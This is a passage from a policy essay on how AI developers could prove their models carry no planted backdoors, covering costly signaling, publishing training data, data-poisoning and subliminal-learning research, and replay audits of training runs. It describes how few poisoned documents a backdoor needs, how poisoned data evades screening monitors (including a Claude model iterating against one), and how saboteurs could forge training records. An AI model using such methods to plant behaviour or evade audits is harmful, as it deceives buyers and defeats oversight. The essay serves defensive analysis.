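A signal also affects the developers that do not send it. In the example, 100 of the 1,080 silent developers, or about 9%, are saboteurs, so an honest developer that cannot send the signal looks far more suspicious than before the signal existed. This is a weaker version of Grossman's result about silence, and it depends on how common the signal is. If only 10% of honest developers and 1% of saboteurs sent it, the share of saboteurs would fall to about 0.2% among senders and rise only slightly, to 2.2%,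 among silent developers. A rare signal can therefore be convincing with little harm to honest developers that don't send it.

### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists have studied costly signals between states for decades. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. Leaders can "sink costs" by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or "tie hands" by arranging to suffer later if they don't do what they said. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that these differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. The other two combinations are instalment costs and reducible costs. The table gives examples of what each of the four could mean for an AI developer.

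| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the outset | No | Building a laboratory where outsiders can test the model |
| Instalment | Later | No | Paying for an inspection every year |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it falls due only if the developer breaks its word | Signing a contract with a penalty for sabotage |
| Reducible | At the outset | Yes, the developer recovers it by keeping its word | Paying a deposit that it gets back after several years without a finding of sabotage |

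Many real signals combine several kinds. For instance, Quek counts building a US nuclear base in an allied country as a sunk cost and maintaining it as an instalment cost. Quek also tested how members of the public respond to each kind.

In the calculation above, sunk and instalment costs are part of c, which honest developers and saboteurs both pay. Penalties and deposits are part of F. An honest developer pays a penalty or loses a deposit only after a false alarm, so these amounts can be large without discouraging honest developers. But they deter saboteurs only if someone can detect a backdoor. Otherwise, a saboteur can safely promise to pay $1 billion if one is found. A deposit has an advantage over a promise to pay because the developer has already handed over the money and cannot refuse to pay later.

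Sunk and instalment costs can help expose sabotage, as well as add to c, if the money helps outsiders look for it. Suppose an annual inspection has a 20% chance of exposing a backdoor. Five independent inspections would have a 67% chance, enough to deter the saboteur in the example if all five took place before it used the backdoor. But if the inspectors used the same method every year, they might miss it every time. Quek also notes that a sender may stop paying instalments, so a buyer would want some assurance that the developer could not cancel the inspections.

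*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds to AI. Its examples include large investments in testing facilities (sunk), sustained verification of AI systems (instalment) and public commitments to test models (tied hands). It classes investment in more interpretable models, whose workings are easier to understand, as a reducible cost. This example is especially relevant to backdoors, because hiding one would be riskier in a model that outsiders could understand better.

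### What reassurance costs the honest sender

A state that makes a threat wants to signal that it is determined, whereas a distrusted developer wants to signal that it is harmless. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that signaling harmlessness is generally harder.

In principle, a signal needs to have a downside only for dishonest senders. Public threats come close to this ideal. Leaders who publicly promise to fight will look weak if they back down, but those who really intend to fight won't back down. Yoder found that the main ways states try to reassure each other usually have a downside for honest states too. A peaceful country that reduces its army becomes more vulnerable, and one that supports international institutions has to pay for them. Honest states may therefore limit themselves to small gestures, which hostile states can easily copy.

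Developers face the same difficulty when a signal reveals trade secrets. An honest company that depends on sales of its products may lose a great deal if competitors learn how it prepares its data, while a saboteur with government funding may hardly care. The signal then costs the honest developer more than the saboteur, the opposite of what Spence's model requires. If the loss of secrets raised the honest developer's cost from $10 million to $27 million, it would lose $1 million by sending the signal, so it would not send it. The saboteur's calculation would not change. Letting inspectors see the data without passing it to competitors could keep the signal affordable, as long as the inspectors were still likely to find sabotage.

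Penalties are also harder to arrange for broken reassurances than for empty threats. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished its leaders less for breaking assurances to foreign countries than for backing down from threats, or did not punish them at all. A developer's compatriots may be similarly indifferent if it deceives foreign customers, especially if it does so on behalf of their own government. In that case, most of F would have to come from abroad, through lost sales or assets that foreign courts can seize.

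Yoder leaves open the possibility of reassurance, and Patell and Guest point out that it need not be complete. An adversary unsure of American intentions may need only enough reassurance to decide against a preventive war. Similarly, a buyer needs only enough evidence to bring its estimate of the likelihood of sabotage below the level it will tolerate.

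## Publishing the training data, the code and the data pipeline

A developer can publish its training data, code and data pipeline to help show that its model is free of sabotage. Lambert argued in Interconnects that nothing short of the training data would fully convince Western companies. Whether the data would convince them depends on how much the developer releases and how likely outsiders are to find sabotage in it.

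### From a summary to the full record

A data pipeline turns raw material into training data. It includes the sources, the filters, the proportions in which the developer mixes the filtered data, and any steps in which other models generate text. A developer can describe the pipeline in a paragraph or release all the training data. Each row in the table adds to the rows above it.

| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can check |
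|---|---|
| A prose summary of the data | Very little, beyond whether the summary fits what the model appears to know |
| The pipeline, with its filters and mixing proportions | Whether the filters give the stated results when rerun on public sources |
| The training code | Whether the software loads files or applies steps that the description leaves out |
| The full corpus, in the order the model read it | Whether a document is in the data, how often it occurs and when the model saw it |
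| Checkpoints | When the model acquired a behaviour, and how it would have turned out with different data |

Most developers publish only a summary of their training data. Alibaba's report on Qwen 3, for example, gives the size of the training corpus (36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects) and explains that older Qwen models generated some of the text. A developer that had sabotaged its model could publish the same summary, so it is little more credible than a promise.

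Outsiders can check part of a detailed pipeline description because much training text comes from public sources. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes copies of billions of web pages, and anyone can run a developer's published filters on them. Suppose a developer reports that its filters keep 12% of the pages in one copy. A reviewer who also gets 12%, and whose pages match a sample from the developer, has good reason to believe that part of the description. She cannot run this check on material with no public original, such as conversations written by contractors or text from another model. Developers use a lot of such material in post-training, where a fairly small dataset can change a model's behaviour considerably.

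A reviewer with the full corpus can search it for specific content. If a bank suspected that the comment "project heron" made its model write unsafe code, it could search the corpus for those words and read the documents that contain them. If it also knew the order in which the documents were used in training, it could see which ones the model was trained on just before its behaviour changed.

Checkpoints let researchers experiment on a model's training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) used checkpoints from Pythia, an older family of fully open models. Pythia's developers had released the code, the checkpoints and the optimizer states, which are running totals that the training algorithm needs to calculate its next adjustment. The researchers could therefore resume training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from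 its midpoint with altered data and see what changed. With only the final weights, they would have had to train a model from scratch.

### Who releases what

Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, is the usual benchmark for full openness. With Olmo 3, in November 2025, Ai2 released models of up to 32 billion parameters along with their training data, code and checkpoints. Its OlmoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. Fully open models have performed somewhat worse than less open ones. In May 2025, just after Alibaba released Qwen 3, Lambert rated the Olmo models of the time as comparable to the older Qwen 2.5.

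The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the AI model Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to the OSAI Index, a European guide to the openness of AI models, the developers released the base model's training data and documented its use. EPFL's *Apertus* explains that the team used only publicly available data, removed personal information, and respected websites' opt-out requests, even retroactively.

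Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026. According to its model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the team continued training the first version on another 4 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger, again using only fully open data. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* site describes the data, code, weights and methods as documented and reproducible. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported more than four million downloads in the first year and plans for version 2.0 in 2027, but also weaknesses on key tasks that made the model less competitive.

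In December 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in the United Arab Emirates released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model, with its data, code and checkpoints. K2-V2 is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi models. An Emirati model is a better test than a Swiss one of whether full openness can overcome distrust of a developer's country, because few buyers distrust Switzerland. Download counts are not enough to tell, because they don't show why people chose a model or whether they would have refused a less open one.

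The leading Chinese developers release much less. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model gives the size of the corpus, 14.8 trillion tokens, but doesn't list its sources. Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, releases more for its Ling models. When Interconnects interviewed the Ling team in 2025, the company had released weights, technical reports, some intermediate checkpoints and software for reinforcement learning (the part of post-training in which better responses earn a higher score), but not the pretraining corpus.

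Ant's Richard Bian presented openness as a sensible strategy for a latecomer and observed that the leaders in AI are not the most open companies. Lambert added that Chinese labs realise Western companies probably won't pay for their services, which leaves open models as their only way to win users and influence. Openness of this kind benefits the developer, and a saboteur that wanted its model in as many companies as possible would have the same reason to choose it.

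Some Chinese groups have published training corpora. In 2023 the company behind the Skywork models released SkyPile, about 150 billion tokens of Chinese web text. Its 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 3.2 trillion tokens, so SkyPile was roughly 5% of the total, and a reviewer who searched it could not have ruled out anything in the rest. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has also released large collections of Chinese web pages. MAP-Neo, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, was released with its full corpus of 4.5 trillion tokens, its code and its checkpoints. Its developers included researchers at the Chinese start-up 01.AI and the University of Waterloo in Canada, which shows that a Chinese company can take part in a fully open release, at least for a small model.

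The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the training content of any general-purpose model, including open-weight ones, that they have put on the European market since August 2025. Companies with older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template has sections for the main public datasets, the websites that supplied the most scraped text (the top 10% of domains for a large company), and synthetic data, including the names of any commercially available models that generated it. This is more than most technical reports contain, but a list of websites cannot reveal a few hundred poisoned pages. Saboteurs must publish a summary too, so publishing one does not set an honest developer apart. A false summary is risky, however, because since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever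 is higher.

### Looking for 250 documents

Even a complete corpus is hard to inspect, because a backdoor may need very little poisoned text. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

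Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would have been 260 million tokens for the largest model. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a Pythia model to switch from English to German, and when they taught Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

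These were crude behaviours, and training a model to write subtly flawed code might require more examples. The largest model tested was also far smaller than today's leading ones. In the language-switching experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. A developer sabotaging its own model could use more poisoned documents, but if it planned to publish the corpus, it would have good reason to use as few as possible.

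If the documents in the 260-billion-token corpus averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be 260 million of them. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of coming across any of the 250. For a 50% chance, she would have to read about 720,000, which would take six years of full-time work at a minute per document.

Software can scan the whole corpus, but false alarms would be a problem. If a program caught 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flagged only one clean document in 1,000, it would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 260,000 clean ones. Someone would still have to tell them apart, which would be easy if the poisoned documents ended in gibberish, as they did in this experiment, but much harder if they contained plausible code with a rare mistake.

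Training a small model on a sample of the corpus can check many of a developer's claims with little compute, but it is a poor way to look for backdoors. A random 10% sample would contain about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the experiments. The small model would probably have no backdoor even if the full model did.

### Data with nothing to see in it

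A reviewer can recognise a document full of gibberish as suspicious, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a case in which the training data contained nothing that looked suspicious. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed any output that contained something other than numbers and trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on the rest. After this training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12%. They called this subliminal learning and showed that a tendency to give harmful answers could spread in the same way. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

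The teacher is a slightly altered version of the model that the student starts from, and the alteration affects everything it writes, including its choice of numbers. Learning to reproduce those choices moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The effect also occurs with ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained a student on faithful paraphrases written by a model with a favourite animal. The student's preference for dolphins rose by about 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference, and by about 18 when the text contradicted it.

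The danger for a buyer is that a developer could publish every training document and an honest reviewer could read them all without noticing anything wrong. Researchers disagree about how often this could happen in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small add-on to a model and leaving its original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights, as developers do in pretraining, the effect disappeared. It also usually faded when they tested the model with different opening instructions from those used in training. Cloud and colleagues had found that traits mostly failed to pass between different families of models. But according to *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), later researchers showed that even backdoors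 can pass between families and survive filtering and paraphrasing.

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. This is more reassuring about traits that a model picks up by accident than about sabotage, because a backdoor's designer wants behaviour that appears only in a particular context.

A saboteur can also practise against screening programs. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed one of Anthropic's Claude models to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data, and Claude could test its attempts against that monitor. Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. Such monitors are only one of Anthropic's defences,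 and the researchers deliberately gave Claude the advantage. But a developer that publishes its own corpus has a similar advantage, because it can run all publicly available screens before release and replace whatever they flag.

### Why the mixture matters

Reviewers who train a model on each suspicious dataset and watch how it behaves, instead of reading the data, can miss a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a Qwen model. The researchers told the model to respond only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. Adding 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users to the training data activated the backdoor, and the model then answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael,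 and never if it did not.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the task of continuing numbers and the name Michael always occur together, so either could be the cue for German, and the model tends to associate German with the task. The clean lists involve the same task without the name or any German, so the model learns to associate German with the name.

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned examples gave obsolete names for birds, and the clean ones gave names still in use. The clean examples raised the share of answers in a 19th-century style from about 8% to 72% when the prompt mentioned Michael. The effect was weaker for harmful behaviour. After training on examples of cheating at tasks, under a prompt that encouraged cheating, about 7% of answers under that prompt were misaligned. Mixing in clean examples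 raised this to about 16%. The researchers also found a similar result when they trained all the weights of a small image classifier, so LoRA cannot fully explain the effect.

A developer could therefore publish several datasets that each pass inspection but produce a backdoor when combined. The effect also depends on the mixing proportions. With 30,000 lists in total, the German effect peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and disappeared when all or none were. So reviewers need the mixing proportions as well as the datasets.

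Researchers are developing data attribution tools, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour without relying on what the example appears to mean. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods on three models. On a Qwen model, the best method worked well for a preference for dogs, where the 30% of examples it ranked highest were enough to produce the full effect, but less well for a preference for elephants. On an Olmo model, ranking whole examples was almost useless except for the dog preference. A reviewer must also know which behaviour to trace, so attribution is more useful for investigating a suspicion than for finding an unknown backdoor.

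Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. Their method trains copies of one model on several datasets written by the same teacher, then compares how the weights change. Skills affect the weights differently from one dataset to the next, while a trait of the teacher affects them similarly each time. By amplifying the consistent part, the researchers could make the model mention the hidden trait openly. So far they have shown this for animal preferences, and the method can miss a trait that only some of the datasets carry. They consider such traits a minor threat because students would not inherit them reliably. That argument does not cover a saboteur who needs only one of the datasets to transmit the trait.

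*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar division. Traits carried by the part of a model that handles its vocabulary were almost perfectly detectable in the tested setting. The researchers left the remaining risk, from conditional behaviour deeper in the network, to provenance checks, which establish where data came from. Gisler, He and Qiu likewise thought that tracking the origin of generated text, and testing the model that wrote it, might succeed where filtering the text fails. Knowing which model wrote machine-generated data may therefore be more useful to a reviewer than having the text itself.

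### What an honest developer gives up

Honest developers also have good reasons to keep their data secret, including the risk of copyright suits. In 2023 Meta listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among the training sources in its paper on the first Llama model. Several authors sued within months and cited that passage. In its Llama 2 paper, Meta mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. Meta later won on the central question of fair use, but such suits can be very expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic had not published its corpus, so secrecy does not prevent such claims, but publication would make them much easier to bring.

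Apertus and Olmo show that developers can build useful models from data they are willing to publish. A company that published its data might have to give up books, paid-for conversations and other material that its competitors use. It would also reveal the best filters and data proportions, which it had paid for experiments to find. Ai2, which built Olmo, is a non-profit, and universities and a public computing centre built Apertus and K2-V2. These institutions have few sales to lose and may even benefit when others copy their methods. Fully open models come mainly from such institutions, which suggests that full disclosure depends at least as much on how a developer earns its money as on its honesty.

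Chinese companies have a further reason for secrecy, because a published corpus might show how much of it came from an American competitor through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee wrote in November that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect model outputs. Their report recommends ways to penalize what they call illicit extraction.

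Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. A developer that had distilled Claude but planted no backdoor would be honest in the sense that matters to a worried buyer, yet publishing its training data would give its accusers evidence of the distillation. This discourages developers from disclosing which model wrote their data, which is what reviewers of machine-written data most need to know.

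A buyer can infer little about sabotage from a developer not publishing its training data, code and data pipeline, because there are many innocent reasons for secrecy and few developers publish everything.

### How much more likely detection becomes

Full disclosure would probably expose a careless saboteur, such as one that left its trigger in thousands of nearly identical documents. A careful one would be much less likely to be caught at first. The risk of detection would grow over time, because the published corpus stays the same while search tools improve, and the saboteur cannot test its backdoor against tools that don't exist yet. But if researchers take five years to find the backdoor, it may already have served its purpose.

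Disclosure helps more once someone has noticed a problem. When Alibaba's Qwen model tried to upload data to a server in Beijing, outsiders could not tell whether the cause was sabotage or confusion. With the training data, they could have searched for the server's address and for examples of similar uploads. They might have found an innocent source, such as a tutorial the model had copied. Publishing the training data can therefore make an accusation easier to prove or refute.

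Nobody has measured these effects on a real corpus, but they would have to be large to deter sabotage. In the earlier example, only a detection probability above 60% would deter a saboteur with $100 million to gain. Suppose publishing everything raised the probability from 5% to 15%. The saboteur could still expect to gain $67.5 million. Deterring it at that probability would require a penalty for exposure of more than $500 million. With a penalty that large, the honest developer, which had $30 million to gain, would publish only if the chance of a false alarm was below about 4%.

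Even the 15% figure holds only if the saboteur publishes the poisoned documents. The saboteur could leave them out, and nobody would notice 250 documents missing from 260 million without a way to check that the published data produced the weights.

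## Proving that the released weights came from the declared training run

The obvious way to check whether published data produced a set of weights is to repeat the training and compare the weights. If a developer had left 250 poisoned documents out of its published corpus, the repeated run would produce different weights. Four separate obstacles underlie the usual objection that nobody can reproduce the pretraining of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), and a government could overcome some of them.

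### What stands in the way of repeating a run

A large state could afford the computing power to repeat a single training run. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, and priced this at about $5.6 million. That excludes earlier experiments, which an auditor would not have to repeat. The largest runs cost far more, but a large state could afford to repeat even one that was a hundred times as expensive. It could not afford to repeat the training of every model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that reran all training would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

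Unpublished training data is more a commercial obstacle than a technical one. A government can demand to see the data in exchange for market access and inspect it in a secure facility so that competitors learn nothing. A foreign developer can still refuse and give up the market.

Rounding is harder to deal with. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU divides long sums among thousands of small processors, and different GPU models divide them differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found that three types of Nvidia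 GPU produced different models from the same software, data order and random seed. An honest rerun can therefore produce different weights, so a rerun can't reveal whether 250 documents are missing. The developer has to control the rounding during the original run, so spending more on the rerun doesn't solve the problem.

Reinforcement learning adds another kind of randomness, because the model generates its own training material by attempting tasks for a score. A difference in the last digit of a calculation can change one word of an attempt, then the rest of the attempt, then every later update. A developer can save the attempts, the scores and the random seeds, which would let an auditor repeat much of the process. The auditor still couldn't rerun scoring that relied on a human grader or a website that has since changed. Choi and colleagues' method does not cover reinforcement learning,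 because it requires the data to exist before training starts.

A government can therefore supply the money and sometimes obtain the data, but it cannot recreate records the developer never kept. With the full data, it could train a new model and use that instead of the released weights. This would remove anything the developer secretly added, but not any poison in the data the developer handed over.

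### Commit, seal, challenge and replay

An auditor can avoid repeating most of the training run by checking a random sample of its steps. Training is a sequence of steps, one for each batch of data. If every step follows correctly from the one before, the final weights must have come from the declared data. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how to check such steps when a client pays another company to fine-tune a model (train an existing model further on a smaller dataset). A developer could use the same procedure to convince a distrustful buyer.

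Before training, the developer commits to its settings, starting weights and dataset by publishing a fingerprint of them. The fingerprint is a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the original. During training, the developer adds a fingerprint for every step, covering the batch, the state of the model and the previous fingerprint, so the records form a chain. Every few steps, the developer also saves a checkpoint with everything needed to resume training, including the weights, the optimizer's running totals, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator.

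When training ends, the developer seals the record by giving the auditor a final fingerprint that depends on the finished weights and all earlier fingerprints. After that, the developer cannot rewrite a step without the auditor noticing. Anyone who downloads the model can compute the file's fingerprint and compare it with the sealed one. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a system that streams its records to the verifier during training, which would leave a saboteur less time to invent a false history.

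Only then does the auditor choose which steps to check. If the developer knew her choice in advance, it could train honestly on those steps and cheat on the rest. The ReplayAudit design therefore takes its random numbers from drand, a public service that keeps issuing new ones, and combines them with the sealed fingerprint. (In the version they tested, the researchers generated the numbers locally after sealing.)

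For each chosen step, the developer hands over the nearest earlier checkpoint and the batches that followed it. The auditor confirms that these match their fingerprints, reruns the training from the checkpoint to the chosen step, and compares the result with the record bit by bit. A mismatch or a missing file counts as a failure.

In one test, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps and planted three faults. They misreported the model's error at step 19 and the size of the weight change at step 35, and skipped an update at step 51. The auditing program drew ten steps at random, accepted seven, and then rejected step 35, because the recorded change was zero but replaying the step gave about 0.085. Separate checks exposed the other two faults. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

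In other runs, the researchers replayed 2,100 steps on Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched exactly. Rounding is therefore unlikely to cause a false alarm against an honest developer, as long as the auditor uses the same type of chip and the same software. All these runs used LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the model.

### How much a sample can catch

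Suppose a run has N steps, of which k are false, and the auditor replays s steps chosen at random. There are C(N, s) ways to choose s steps from N, and C(N − k, s) of them miss every false step. The chance of catching at least one false step is therefore

1 − C(N − k, s)/C(N, s).

Suppose an auditor replays 800 steps, or 1%, of an 80,000-step run. If a saboteur spreads 250 undeclared documents across 250 different steps, the auditor has about a 92% chance of catching the sabotage. That chance falls to 1% if the saboteur puts all 250 into a single step. The table gives the chances for other cases.

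| False steps | 1% of steps replayed | 5% replayed | 20% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 250 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Replaying a 1% sample of V3's training would cost only about $56,000 at DeepSeek's own price, if the company had kept the necessary records. The saboteur in the earlier example, with $100 million to gain, gave up once the probability of detection exceeded 60%. The auditor could reach that probability by replaying 0.4% of the steps if 250 steps were false, but she would have to replay more than 60% of them if only one was.

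A saboteur would therefore want to cheat in as few steps as possible. Using 250 documents in one step might not leave a lasting backdoor, because a single ordinary update changes the weights only slightly. The developer could instead train a sabotaged model elsewhere and record the jump from the clean weights to the sabotaged ones as a single training step. A large jump would stand out when the auditor compared checkpoints, so she should replay the largest changes as well as a random sample. Choi and colleagues warn that small changes to the weights could also insert a backdoor, and their method cannot detect those.

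Xia and colleagues tried to raise the chance of picking a false step by replaying more of the steps whose reported figures looked unusual. In 200-step runs, the most unusual 15% of steps included 9 of the 15 where they had quadrupled the learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment), but only 1 of the 15 where they had skipped an update. In a separate comparison of audits with the same chance of picking a false step, this approach cut auditing time by 49% or 67% for learning-rate faults and increased it by 38% for skipped updates. A few poisoned documents might not produce unusual figures, and a dishonest developer could smooth the figures it reports.

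Replay does not catch the 250 documents if the saboteur includes them in the declared dataset. Every step matches because the record is accurate, and Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. Replay does stop a saboteur from leaving the poisoned documents out of the declared data, which gives reviewers a chance of finding them, but only if they can search the whole dataset. An auditor who replays 1% of the steps needs to see only a few per cent of the data, which suits a developer with trade secrets but leaves most of the data unexamined.

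### From approximate to exact matches

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, the first widely studied scheme of this kind, which lets a model's owner show that it did the training. The owner hands over its checkpoints, and a verifier retrains the model between some of them. The verifier accepts the record if the resulting weights are close enough to the owner's, without requiring an exact match, because rounding can cause some differences.

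Other researchers soon worked out how to forge such records. A saboteur could train a model on poisoned data, then use their methods to construct a clean-looking training history that ends in the same weights. The saboteur could pick "random" starting weights that were already close to the final ones, or craft batches of data that pushed the weights in the desired direction. Another option would be to join the beginning of a clean run to the end of a poisoned one and disguise the jump by inserting weighted averages of the two models as extra checkpoints.

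Choi and colleagues designed a "proof of training data" to defeat these forgeries. The developer has to derive its random seed from a fingerprint of the whole dataset, and the seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in the dataset changes both, so the developer cannot tailor a batch to the point in training when it will be used.

The second part of their method relies on memory. A model predicts a passage slightly better just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. For each passage d and set of weights W, the researchers calculate

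M(d, W) = average error on unseen text − error on d.

In a genuine record, M is highest at the checkpoint just after the model trained on the passage. In a glued record, the model has not memorized the data from before the join, and averaged checkpoints also lack the pattern. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The test worked on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, and the memorization effect also appeared in Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters.

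This test cannot reveal undeclared documents, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for, but retraining part of the run can reveal them. When the researchers added 5% of extra program code to one segment of a GPT-2 run, the retrained weights differed noticeably from the recorded ones. However, the added code came to about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as many as in the 250 poisoned documents that created a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect inserted backdoors. It is better suited to catching a developer that hides a large dataset, such as a collection of another company's outputs.

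To catch a few hundred documents, the auditor needs to eliminate all rounding differences. Srivastava and colleagues had both parties calculate with more digits than they needed and then round. This removes most differences, but fails when the two results are on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, one machine might get 2.4999 and round to 2 while the other gets 2.5001 and rounds to 3. So the trainer records which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. With this method, three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

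Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, instead wrote software that performs every addition in a fixed order on any machine. It made training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters about 60% slower on one type of GPU. They also designed a way to settle disputes between parties that have run the same training. If a developer and an auditor end up with different weights, they compare fingerprints to find the first step at which they disagree, and then the first operation within that step. A referee recomputes that operation to see who is wrong, and will accept the correct result if at least one party is honest. This also protects an honest developer from a hostile auditor who falsely claims that the weights don't match.

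Gensyn, the company behind Verde, has since applied this approach to a complete pretraining run. In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs. They published the data, the code, a fingerprint for each of the 80,957 steps and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can replay a step on a single machine, even a recent Mac, by doing each GPU's work in turn. For most of the run, a step took the cluster 28 seconds, so one H100 would need up to 22 minutes. The researchers hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps and together cover the entire run, which would reveal undeclared data even if it was used in only one step.

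This precision made training about five times slower than with well-optimised ordinary software. The run took 27.8 days. Partly because of the cost, the researchers used only a tenth as much data as Ai2 used for a comparable Olmo model, and their model scored lower on average (25.4 against 31.9). Donaghy and colleagues also write that an auditor can be absolutely certain which biases the model may have. This claim is too strong, because an auditor can be certain which documents the model was trained on but may not recognise what it learned from them.

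Some researchers still accept approximate matches. *OVIG* (2026) compares the adjustments that two machines calculate and allows for the differences that arise even without cheating, so the auditor can use different hardware from the developer. Xia and colleagues argue in *ReplayAudit* that tolerances in general could let a saboteur build up a hidden change from many small deviations that each pass the test.

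### Proofs that reveal no data

Replay requires the developer to show an auditor at least some of its data. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by showing cryptographically that a computation followed stated rules, without revealing anything else about the private inputs. The developer commits to its data and weights, trains the model and produces a proof for each step. Anyone can then check the proofs without repeating the training.

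An older test by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds shows that checking a calculation can take much less computation than redoing it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Redoing the calculation would take about 69 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers r and check whether A × (B × r) equals C × r, which takes about 50 million. If C is wrong and she draws each number in r from a billion possibilities, the chance that she misses the error is at most one in a billion. Zero-knowledge systems use related random checks but also hide the numbers. For functions that are hard to express as sums, the developer proves that each result appears in an agreed table.

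The developer has to do the extra computation that a proof requires. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proves LoRA fine-tuning steps on models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review of such systems, reports that the proof takes 122 to 249 seconds per step on one GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would therefore take 34 to 69 hours. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports only 17 to 31 seconds per step with two to four GPUs, but the review lists the size of its model as not reported, so the two results are hard to compare.

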